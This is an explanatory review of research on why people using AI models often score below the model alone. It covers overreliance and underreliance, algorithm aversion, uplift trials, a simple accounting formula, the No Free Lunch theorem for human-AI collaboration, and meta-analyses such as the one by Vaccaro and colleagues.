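# Users misjudging which AI outputs to trust, and why people with AI can do worse than the AI alone

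## What it means for a user with an AI to do worse than the AI alone

Even when a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, does a task well, a person using it often does worse than the model would alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of work on human-AI teams, describes this as the usual pattern for judgements and decisions, with better results for creating content. One cause is that people misjudge which outputs to trust, rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones.

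People made both errors before chatbots existed. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, then showed them another estimate, 163 pounds, and let them revise their guess. Some were told that an algorithm had computed the estimate. The true weight was 164 pounds, and an accurate answer earned a place in a prize draw, so people could hardly do better than copy the estimate. On average, those who were told it came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it. Someone who first guessed 140 pounds and moved that far would finish at about 150, which is 14 pounds off, after seeing an estimate that was one pound off.

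*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes an example of the opposite error. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring a correct model output, and overreliance is accepting a wrong one. Users can make either mistake on the same question. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran a trivia tournament for teams of people and AI systems, described in *AI, Take the Wheel*. One team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players guessed nitrogen. One of their AI teammates then answered carbon, with a stated confidence of 93%, and the other answered nitrogen, with 87%. The team kept nitrogen and was right. Switching to carbon would have been overreliance. If the team had first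 guessed carbon and kept it, that would have been underreliance on the AI that answered correctly.

Neither word implies that the person was foolish. Accepting an answer from a source that is right 19 times in 20 can be reasonable, but it is still overreliance when the source is wrong. The general tendency to give automated recommendations more weight than they deserve is called automation bias, and the tendency to give them less is called automation neglect.

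### Three scores

The phrase "worse with AI" needs a stated comparison. The person-alone score is a person's accuracy on a task without the model. The model-alone score is the model's accuracy when it does the whole task without human intervention. The assisted score is a person's accuracy on the same task while using the model. Assisted underperformance means that the assisted score is lower than the model-alone score.

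A user can do worse than the AI alone and still do much better than they would without it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard biology questions to people with little or no training in the field. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, but the models alone often scored higher still.

The model-alone score also depends on researchers' choices. In the trivia tournament, each team had two AI teammates. Picking one of them at random would have given the right answer 59.4% of the time, and always picking the better one would have given 77.6%. People with AI often do worse than the AI alone, but these teams reached 81.7%, above both figures. On one long virology task, Zhang and colleagues counted a model's refusal to answer as a zero, which lowers the model-alone score for reasons unrelated to ability.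 Anyone claiming that people did worse than "the AI" therefore needs to specify which model, what input it received, and whether the score is an average or the best of several.

### Judgement, elicitation and execution

Suppose a student is trying to keep cells alive in a dish and asks a model why they keep dying. She doesn't mention how often she changes the liquid they grow in, so the model names the wrong cause. This is elicitation loss, because she never got the model's best answer. She might instead describe everything and get the right diagnosis, but dismiss it because she had already decided that the incubator was at fault. This is judgement loss, the part of assisted underperformance that comes from accepting or rejecting the wrong outputs. Or she might believe the right diagnosis but then contaminate the dish with an unsteady hand. This is a failure of execution, which better judgement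 about AI would not have prevented.

In principle, a log of the conversation can separate failures of judgement from failures of elicitation. The user misjudged the output if the right answer appeared on the screen and they submitted something else. If it never appeared but the model could have produced it, the user failed to elicit it. In practice the two overlap, since a user who stops at the first plausible reply has misjudged that reply and also failed to draw out a better one. Zhang and colleagues give both explanations for their novices' shortfall, writing that users were not eliciting the strongest contributions and, elsewhere, that underreliance may account for part of it.

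A person who gave the model the whole task and accepted every output would get the same score as the model. Overreliance, meaning accepting wrong answers, therefore puts someone below the model only when those answers are worse than the ones the model would have given alone, perhaps because the question left something out or because a better answer was also available.

A language model can't do laboratory work by itself, so there is no model-alone score to compare with the performance of people using it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks, some with models and some with only the internet. They found no significant difference in how many completed the main sequence of tasks. The models had done very well on written biology tests, but bench work is a different task,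 so the contrast between the models' test scores and the novices' laboratory results is not assisted underperformance in the strict sense.

Hong and colleagues offer several explanations, which match the division above fairly well. Novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong or incomplete reply. They may also not know how to get the most from a model. Of those with access, 40% never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Some of what novices needed was physical technique, which may be easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial could not establish how much each factor contributed.

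### Misuse, disuse and two findings about algorithms

Engineering psychologists studied these errors for decades before language models existed, mostly in people who ran machinery. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley gave the field its vocabulary. *Misuse* was overreliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or to make biased decisions. *Disuse* was the neglect or underuse of automation. They added *abuse*, for designers and managers who automate a function without regard to what that does to the people left operating it. (In writing on AI risk, "misuse" now usually means using a model to do harm on purpose. "Overreliance" and "underreliance" avoid the confusion.)

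They traced much disuse to false alarms, which even a good alarm can produce in large numbers when faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 checks, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also sounds on 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. Over 100,000 checks, it will sound for 99 real faults and give 999 false alarms. An operator who learns that ten alarms in eleven are false will start to ignore them, including the real ones. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, treated it as already established that operators often both underuse their aids and rely on them too much.

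Lee and See describe what good reliance would look like. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, since people may trust a system but lack the time to use it. Trust is well *calibrated* when its level matches what the system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. They also ask for *resolution*, meaning that trust should rise and fall with capability, and *specificity*, meaning that trust should attach to particular functions of the system. Resolution and specificity matter a great deal for language models, which may answer one question well and the next one badly. A user might accept 80% of the outputs of a model that is right 80% of the time. The averages match, but if every output the user rejects is right, the user has discarded a quarter of the model's right answers.

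*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) had participants play a business-school admissions officer and predict how well real applicants had done. Some first saw how 15 forecasts by a statistical model compared with the true outcomes, some saw this for their own forecasts, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on their own estimates or the model's for ten more forecasts. Across five studies, the model outperformed the people, but those who had seen it forecast were less likely to choose it, even when they had watched it beat them. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after the same mistake. Much the same happened in the trivia tournament, where an AI teammate answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the correct answer was Christ. Its team immediately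 asked to silence it for the rest of the game.

Logg and colleagues found that people relied more on advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people, an effect they named algorithm appreciation. In the weight-guessing experiment, two groups received the same advice of 163 pounds. People who believed it came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way towards it, while those who believed it was the average guess of earlier participants moved theirs only 30%.

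Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation are more compatible than their names suggest. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to choose between an algorithm and a human forecaster, often themselves, after seeing the algorithm err. Logg and colleagues compared advice from an algorithm with advice from other people, and their participants had not seen the algorithm fail. Among participants in the 2015 studies who had not seen the model err, more chose the model than the human. Algorithm appreciation weakened when the alternative was the person's own estimate. It also weakened among experienced forecasters, who relied less on the algorithm than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

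The 45% matters more for assisted underperformance than the gap between 45% and 30%. Even people who preferred the algorithm's advice gave it less than half the weight in their final answer, although it was almost exactly right. People can prefer algorithms to other people and still rely far too little on both. Stated preference is also a weak guide to behaviour. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people divide about equally when they make a simple choice between a human and an algorithm across varied settings. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), the preference did not affect final donation decisions, which were the same whether participants had talked to an AI, a person or nobody.

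### Uplift trials

Governments and AI companies want to know whether a model would help someone without expertise cause serious harm, for example with a biological weapon. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists three main ways to find out: automated tests, red-teaming (in which experts try to draw out dangerous behaviour), and human uplift trials.

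Uplift is how much better a person can do a task with an AI model than the same person could with only other resources, such as the internet. Since nobody can attempt a task afresh twice, trials usually assign people at random to work with or without the model and compare the groups. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and stresses that observing that a model can produce harmful output is not enough to measure uplift. Other writers define uplift differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that RAND, a research institute, counts any gain in human performance from AI access, while OpenAI has used the term for changes between model versions.

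It can be hard to keep the comparison group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such tests, notes that search engines now contain AI and that participants may consult a chatbot at home. A trial that compares only people with and without AI also can't show whether people with AI do worse than the AI alone. To measure that, researchers must also run the model by itself on the same tasks.

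*RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) observes that uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about AI. But trials are slow and costly, which *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats as a hard limit on their use in continuing risk assessment. Automated tests are much cheaper, but they score the model alone. Those scores overstate what a novice with the model can do if novices reliably fall short of them, and understate it if novices gain from hours of back-and-forth with several models. Zhang and colleagues raise both possibilities.

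The cause of a shortfall matters as much as its size. Users who misjudge the model's answers can recover much of the loss by deferring to it more often, and those who struggle to get good answers from it can improve with practice. Neither change helps much if the user cannot carry out the procedure. A gap measured in a trial is therefore a poor safety margin until its cause is known, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

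### Why a fluent answer gives few warnings

People who do not know what they are talking about often hesitate, go vague or misuse technical words, and listeners have long practice at noticing. A language model produces wrong answers by the same process as right ones, and they usually have the same clean grammar, confident tone and orderly layout. Because the signs a listener would use are mostly missing, the user has to judge the answer by its content, which takes some of the knowledge they came to the model to get.

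The trivia tournament gives some idea of which cues people use to judge AI answers. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the AI teammates' explanations and tested how well each one predicted whether the answer was right and whether players would choose it. The best predictors of a right answer were ratings of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question (76% accuracy from that feature alone) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%). Quotations (70%) and similarity to the question's wording and meaning (63% to 66%) predicted players' choices. Only grounding in evidence from the question ranked high as a predictor of both. The players were experienced and the task was familiar to them, so novices might well do worse. The study only observed players' choices, so it cannot establish that surface features such as quotations caused them.

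The AIs' confidence scores did not make up the difference. When players revised an answer based on these scores, they were right 52.3% of the time. In one case, players did better by ignoring the scores. They rejected an answer with 95% confidence, which was also their own first guess, and chose the correct answer, which had 80% confidence, because its explanation cited the text of the question.

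In a planted-error experiment, researchers deliberately make some of the AI's advice wrong and count how often people follow it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared helpful AI advisers with unhelpful ones. People who received feedback rated the helpful advisers as more reliable and less often mistaken, and their reliance on the unhelpful advisers' hints fell from 29% to 4%. Without feedback, people's ratings did not distinguish the two. In conversation, the AI was far more persuasive when it argued for a true answer than for a false one, so people can partly judge whether fluent text is correct. But they learned mostly from finding out what the right answer had been.

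Outside an experiment, users have to get that feedback themselves. Finding out whether an output is right can take time, money and skill, and can involve risk. Checking a short computer program may take only the few seconds needed to run it and see whether it fails. Checking a laboratory protocol may take days of work and kill a batch of cells, and even then a novice may not know whether the instructions were wrong or they made a mistake in following them.

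## How accepting and rejecting answers adds up to a gain or a loss

In the simplest case, a model gives one answer to a question and the user either accepts it or works out their own. Five quantities then determine the assisted score:

- *p*, the model's accuracy
- *s*, the chance that the user accepts an answer that is right
- *f*, the chance that the user accepts an answer that is wrong
- *hc*, the user's own accuracy after rejecting a right answer
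- *hw*, the user's own accuracy after rejecting a wrong answer

Overreliance is *f*, and underreliance is 1 − *s*. *hc* can be above zero, because someone who distrusts the model's arithmetic may redo the sum and get the same figure.

The user can finish with the right answer in three ways. They can accept a right answer, which happens on a share *p* × *s* of the questions. They can reject a right answer and reach it anyway, which adds *p* × (1 − *s*) × *hc*. Or they can reject a wrong answer and find the right one, which adds (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *hw*. Together these give:

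assisted score = *p*[*s* + (1 − *s*)*hc*] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*hw*

The model alone scores *p*, so subtracting *p* gives the user's effect on the result:

assisted score − *p* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*hw* − *p*(1 − *s*)(1 − *hc*)

A user and a model together score higher than the model alone only if the user changes more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) count the same changes for AI systems that revise their own answers, calling the first kind rescues and the second regressions. They also count overrides that replace one wrong answer with another, which don't change the score.

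### The same user with a better model

For example, a user with *s* = 0.8, *f* = 0.5, *hc* = 0.5 and *hw* = 0.3 answers 1,000 questions with a model that is right on 500. The user rejects 100 of the model's right answers and still gets 50 of those questions right, so the pair loses 50 right answers. The user also rejects 250 of the 500 wrong answers and corrects 75 of them. The pair finishes with 525 right answers, 25 more than the model alone. The table compares this with two other cases.

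| Model's right answers | User's accuracy after rejecting | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Assisted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | *hc* = 0.5, *hw* = 0.3 | 50 | 75 | 52.5% |
| 900 | *hc* = 0.5, *hw* = 0.3 | 90 | 15 | 82.5% |
| 900 | *hc* = 0.1, *hw* = 0 | 162 | 0 | 73.8% |

With the 90% model, the same user behaves no differently but scores 7.5 points below the model alone, because a better model leaves them fewer errors to correct and more right answers to replace with wrong ones. The user in the last row accepts and rejects answers exactly as before but knows much less about the subject, and loses another 8.7 points. Novices are closer to this user, since they have little knowledge to rely on when they reject the model's answer.

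A user breaks even with the model when (1 − *f*)*hw* divided by (1 − *s*)(1 − *hc*) equals *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds that the model is right. For the more knowledgeable user, the ratio is 0.15 to 0.10, or 1.5, so this user breaks even with a model that is 60% accurate. With a less accurate model, the user does better than the model alone, and with a more accurate one, worse. To do better than a 90% accurate model, a user needs a ratio above 9, and to do better than a 99% accurate model, a ratio above 99.

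These figures hold the user's habits fixed while the model changes, but real users may change their habits too. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people quickly come to overrely on highly capable systems and underrely on weaker ones. If *s* rises along with *p*, the loss with a strong model will be smaller than the table suggests. The formula also takes the rates as given, while models of belief updating, such as those for radiologists, are meant to explain them.

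### Accepting everything

A user who accepts every answer has *s* = 1 and *f* = 1, so the formula gives *p*. This is a useful benchmark, because anyone who scores below *p* would have done better by accepting everything.

Overreliance on a single answer affects the score only by reducing the repairs, (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*hw*, which cannot fall below zero, so only spoiled right answers can pull the score below *p*. In the example with the 90% model, a user who stopped accepting wrong answers would go from 82.5% to 84%, still below the model's 90%, while one who stopped rejecting right answers would reach 91.5%. With the 50% model, ending overreliance would help more than ending underreliance, bringing the score to 60% rather than 57.5%.

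Overreliance can leave people worse off than without the model. A person who scores 70% unaided and accepts every answer from a model that scores 60% loses ten percentage points. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested an AI fact-checking assistant on claims the model was unsure about. It found that the forms of help that raised people's accuracy most when the assistant was right also lowered it most when the assistant was wrong, so they produced no overall improvement.

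Accepting every answer can also leave the user and AI well below the best score they could have reached together. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) divides this shortfall in two by comparing the real user with an ideal one who accepts the same share of answers but picks the best ones to accept. The difference between their scores is discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell good answers from bad. The rest is reliance loss, which comes from accepting too many or too few. Someone who accepts everything has only reliance loss, because the ideal user would accept the same answers.

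### Tasks with two options

On a yes-or-no question, rejecting the model's answer means choosing the other one. The user is therefore always wrong after rejecting a right answer (*hc* = 0) and always right after rejecting a wrong one (*hw* = 1). The assisted score simplifies to *ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*).

Schoeffer and colleagues consider a model that is right on seven questions out of ten and a user who accepts seven of its answers. If the user accepts the seven right ones, the pair scores 100%. If the user instead rejects three right answers and accepts all the wrong ones, it scores 40%. A user who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and so accepts both at the same rate, averages 58%. On average, such a user can never beat a model that is better than chance, whatever share of its answers they accept.

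They also show that a user who rejects too many answers can't beat the model, even with perfect judgement. To have a chance, the user must accept a share of its answers greater than 2*p* − 1, which is 40% for a 70% accurate model and 80% for a 90% accurate one. Someone who overrides 20 of 100 answers from the 90% model at best corrects all ten errors but also turns ten right answers into wrong ones.

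*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured these rates in an experiment with 240 people, who judged whether used cars were overpriced. GPT-5.1 gave the advice, and the researchers chose listings on which it was right exactly 75% of the time. Across four versions of the display, participants accepted 68% to 77% of the right advice and 56% to 65% of the wrong advice. Their accuracy was between 62% and 67%, so every group would have done better by accepting all the advice. To beat a model that is right 75% of the time, people must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. With the plainest display, they rejected 44% of the wrong answers and 32% of the right ones, a ratio of about 1.4. More detailed displays raised accuracy mainly because people agreed with the AI more often.

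The experiment had no group working without advice, so it can't show whether the AI helped. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison with ten datasets, on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases it disagreed with people's own judgement and was right, and in 13% it disagreed and was wrong. When it disagreed, people adopted the right advice 34% of the time and rejected the wrong advice 80% of the time.

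In 100 average cases, people passed up about 14 right answers from the AI and avoided about 10 wrong ones, which left them three or four points below the AI. They still did better than they would have alone, because switching from their first answers gained them about seven right answers and lost them fewer than three. These are rough averages over very different tasks, and in some of the datasets people with advice outscored the AI.

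Wrong answers are hard to reject partly because people and models find the same cases difficult. In cases where the AI was wrong and one person had disagreed with it, Berger and colleagues found that a second person, who saw no advice, chose the AI's wrong answer 53% of the time. These shared errors raise *f* on yes-or-no questions, and on open questions they also lower *hw*. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives how the errors of people and models must relate for a person and a model together to do better than either alone. Current models did not meet those conditions on a range of real forecasting questions, and prompting them to err differently from people had little effect.

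### Several answers, long conversations and misleading input

The formula assumes that the user sees one answer and that the model had the same information as when it worked alone. When the user sees several answers, overreliance can make the pair do worse than the model alone, because accepting a wrong answer may mean passing over a right one. Ma and Zhang sampled 16 responses to each of 150 competition-mathematics questions from three open models. The most frequent answer was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time. A reader who always recognised the right answer would gain nine points over the majority vote, while one who was persuaded by wrong minority answers could do much worse than the vote. In more than half of the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the 16 responses was right, so even a perfect choice among them would not have helped.

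People don't seem to use the extra answers very well. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed people a model's top two answers on 122 questions where its confidence was low. This raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, and a second option might have helped most, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. A second answer can also entrench a mistake. In the trivia tournament described earlier, Gor and colleagues found that when one AI teammate agreed with a team's wrong first guess, the team failed to adopt a correct suggestion 64.5% of the time. But teams found the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither they nor the AIs had it at first, so wrong answers can sometimes help people reach a right one.

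Long conversations change *p* itself. A test of the model alone normally supplies the whole question at once, whereas users tend to add details as they go. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers split mathematics problems into pieces and revealed them over several turns. All 15 models did substantially worse, mainly because they guessed at the missing details and tried to answer too early. Deleting the models' earlier replies recovered part of the lost performance. Chen, Wu and Leskovec report in *Found in Conversation* (2026) that frontier models have this weakness too. Their training method brought smaller models back to 92–100% of their single-turn performance, which suggests that the models already had the ability. Liu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), likewise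 attribute the drop to a breakdown in communication between user and model.

The accounting can cover this if *q* is the model's accuracy on what the user actually told it. A user who accepts every answer then scores *q*, and the difference *p* − *q* is elicitation loss. Suppose a model scores 90% on complete questions but only 70% on a user's piecemeal ones. The user from the first two rows of the table would score 67.5% with it. Of the 22.5 points lost, 20 come from elicitation and 2.5 from judgement. Someone who compared only the 90% with the 67.5% might blame the user's judgement for nearly all of the loss.

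Users can also lead a model to a wrong answer by suggesting it. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on clinical questions, presenting the possible answers one after another. Accuracy and the models' ability to resist incorrect suggestions fell by up to 30% on average, and by 65% in some models. Models that had at first declined to answer switched to a suggestion about equally often whether it was right or wrong. Users are especially likely to accept their own mistake when a model repeats it, and they will then seem to have trusted the model too much, even though the error began with them.

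### The No Free Lunch theorem

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved that no rule of following whichever is more confident, the person or the AI, is safe from these losses in general, even if the person makes no psychological errors.

They consider yes-or-no questions on which each party gives a probability that the answer is yes. Both are calibrated, which means that among the cases where a party gives 75%, three quarters really are yes. Working alone, each answers yes above 50% and no below it. A collaboration rule is any fixed rule that turns the two probabilities into a single answer, for example by averaging them or by following the more confident party. The theorem concerns rules that never do worse than the less accurate party, on any possible set of cases. Every such rule must always follow the same party, except where the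 other is completely certain. (When the favoured party gives exactly 50%, the rule must always break the tie the same way.)

A small example, built by the method of their proof, shows what goes wrong. A person and a model judge whether nine used cars are overpriced, and seven of them are. The model can't tell the two fairly priced cars from six of the overpriced ones, so it gives each of those eight a 75% chance of being overpriced. The person can't tell the two fairly priced cars from the seventh overpriced one, so the person gives each of those three a 33% chance.

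| Cars | Truth | Model's probability of "overpriced" | Person's probability of "overpriced" | Answer from the more confident party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fairly priced | 75% | 33% | Overpriced (wrong) |
| 6 | Overpriced | 75% | 100% | Overpriced (right) |
| 1 | Overpriced | 100% | 33% | Overpriced (right) |

The model alone gets seven of the nine cars right, and the person alone gets eight. Following whichever is more confident gets seven, because 75% is further from 50% than 33% is. If the two swap roles on nine more cars, each alone gets 15 of the 18 right, but following the more confident one gets 14, which is worse than either.

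The person and the model are both calibrated. But the model's 75% is an average over eight cars, and none of the cars in that group to which the person gives 33% is overpriced. A calibrated party's probabilities match outcomes on average, but they can be badly off for the cases where the other party disagrees.

The theorem allows for a pair that beats both its members. In this example, answering "fairly priced" whenever one party gives 75% and the other 33% would get all 18 right. But nobody could know this from the probabilities alone, and on some other set of cars the same rule would do worse than both parties. Peng and colleagues identify two things that could solve this problem. One is independence between the parties' predictions, which people can't normally guarantee when they work with an AI. The other is data that records both parties' predictions together with the true answers, from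 which the pair can learn whom to follow and when.

Such data may not be enough if the person knows things that no system records. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, studied systems that decide case by case whether the person or the model should answer. The system has to identify the cases where each is better, which becomes harder as the person's expertise grows. It can't do this perfectly when that expertise depends on information it can't observe, such as what a doctor has learned from knowing a patient for a long time.

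The exception for certainty leaves one safe way to collaborate, in which one party makes the decisions and the other steps in only when it is certain of an error. High confidence is not enough, because even judgments made with calibrated 95% confidence can be wrong in most of the cases where the other party disagrees. For someone working with an accurate model, this would mean accepting its answers by default and overriding only those they can prove wrong, which is practical only where proof takes little effort.

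The theorem also depends on counting right and wrong answers. If the score is instead the squared distance between a stated probability and the truth, averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the less accurate party, but beating both is harder. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of scores on two-option tasks, a rule that always gives a result between the two probabilities can't improve on whichever was closer to the truth in each case. The combined probability sometimes has to be higher or lower than both. For example, if yes and no are equally likely at first and two parties with independent evidence each arrive at 80%, the combined probability should be about 94%. Peng and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to questions with more than two possible answers.

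## Trials that score the person, the model and the two together

The formula shows that a user can lower a good model's score, but not how often or by how much. To find out, researchers score the person alone, the model alone and the two together on the same tasks. The biology trials with novices use the same comparison.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments of this kind, on tasks ranging from classifying images to writing code. A search for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 found 5,126, and the experiments come from the 74 that reported all three scores. These papers yielded 370 comparisons.

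### The average loss

The experiments scored people in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to a common measure, Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread around their average), with a small correction for small samples. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a *g* of −0.23 means one average is 2.3 points lower than the other.

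On average, people using AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.39 to −0.07, so the true average loss could be very small or moderate, but is unlikely to be zero. In the same experiments, people using AI did a good deal better on average than people working alone, with a gain of 0.64.

The −0.23 includes experiments in which the person alone did better than the AI, so it does not quite measure how much worse people with AI do than the AI alone. Where the AI was better alone, people using it fell short of it by 0.54, which is the relevant figure for someone working with a model that is better than they are. Where people were better alone, using the AI improved their performance by 0.46.

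Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from one study, in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time on both. When people had to spot fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. When they classified pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The AI's accuracy was the same on both tasks, so it can't explain why people with the AI did worse than the AI alone on the reviews but better on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI on it. This is plausible, since people who score 55% alone are barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they would have to be much better than that to beat a model that is 73% accurate.

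The average was −0.27 for decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 for creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. This difference was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks could be due to chance because there were only 34 comparisons. Decision tasks made up about 85% of the total. One possible reason for the difference is that a person making something can supply the idea and leave the routine work to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three experiments divided the work into parts in advance.

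These averages combine very different results. Differences beyond chance made up 97.7% of the variation between experiments, and the moderators that Vaccaro and colleagues examined explain only some of those differences. The overall loss does not depend on any single paper, since the average stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 whichever one was left out.

### A strict benchmark

"The better of the two" is a demanding standard, and an organisation that has not yet run the experiment doesn't know whether the person or the model will do better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues defend the standard by arguing that people who promote human-AI teams usually assume the team will beat both its members, since otherwise one could use the better member alone. They accept that where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, the right comparison is with the person alone.

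The choice of benchmark matters in practice. According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 that where AI alone consistently outperforms people alone, it also outperforms the two together. They concluded that keeping a human in the loop to correct the AI's errors will probably make care worse.

In comments published in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee who reviewed a draft of the 2024 meta-analysis objected that hospitals and courts insist on human oversight mainly because they fear rare, serious errors, which average scores don't capture. Suppose a model reads 95 of 100 scans correctly, and one of its five errors is a missed tumour. A radiologist who catches the tumour but wrongly overrules the model on three trivial findings lowers the score to 93. Most patients would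 still want the radiologist there. Vaccaro and colleagues took up the point in the published version and suggested measures that account for how serious each error is.

The objection shows that a lower average can hide a benefit, but not that people with AI catch the serious errors. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026), a study of teams checking published research, gives mixed evidence. Teams that used AI as an assistant did better than those that let it lead, so human judgement added something. But the AI-assisted teams were worse at detecting major errors than teams without AI.

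Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that participants misjudged the AI because the experiments gave them no chance to learn how good it was. They re-examined the 74 papers and found that a typical participant had one session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included a condition with feedback. The average was +0.12 in conditions with feedback and −0.17 in those without, and the gap was widest where the AI also explained its answers (+0.30 against −0.31).

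This is plausible, because feedback sharply cut people's reliance on bad hints in the experiment with consistently wrong advisers. But the evidence is thin. The overall difference between conditions with and without feedback could be due to chance, and no experiment assigned feedback at random, so the conditions that gave it may have differed in other ways. The lack of feedback also doesn't make the experiments unrealistic, since someone who asks a chatbot about a headache or a contract may not learn for months, if ever, whether the answer was right.

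### A later meta-analysis

Most of the AI systems in the 2024 meta-analysis were not generative, so its results might not carry over to chatbots. The loss may also have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that when Vaccaro and colleagues restricted the analysis to studies from 2022 and 2023, they found no overall gain or loss.

In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for only generative AI. They had AI agents search for experiments, decide which ones qualified and extract the numbers. By October 2026 the agents had gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier set. People using generative AI outscored people working alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of the person alone or the AI alone by 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52).

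The loss persisted, although the two intervals overlap too much to say that it grew. It shrank to 0.20 when the researchers left out eight experiments with unusual results. Automated extraction adds some risk of error, but a recheck of the numbers from 30 papers, using a different company's model, found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. A bigger limitation is that the agents accepted only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models in them are probably well behind those people use now.

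Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, about 9%, included a score for the AI alone. In the rest, people with AI could have done much worse than the AI alone, and the results wouldn't show it.

### Doctors with GPT-4

The best-known example is a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023 they gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. For each case, the doctors wrote down three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing who had written them.

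Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points higher than the doctors who used it.

The size of the gap is less certain than the medians suggest. GPT-4 answered only six cases, three times each, and the interval for its lead over the unaided doctors ran from 2 to 30 percentage points. The marking may also have helped GPT-4, because many of the marks came from listing findings for and against each diagnosis. A model does this in seconds, while the doctors using GPT-4 took nearly nine minutes over a typical case. Those doctors may have lost some points because they wrote less, rather than because their diagnoses were worse.

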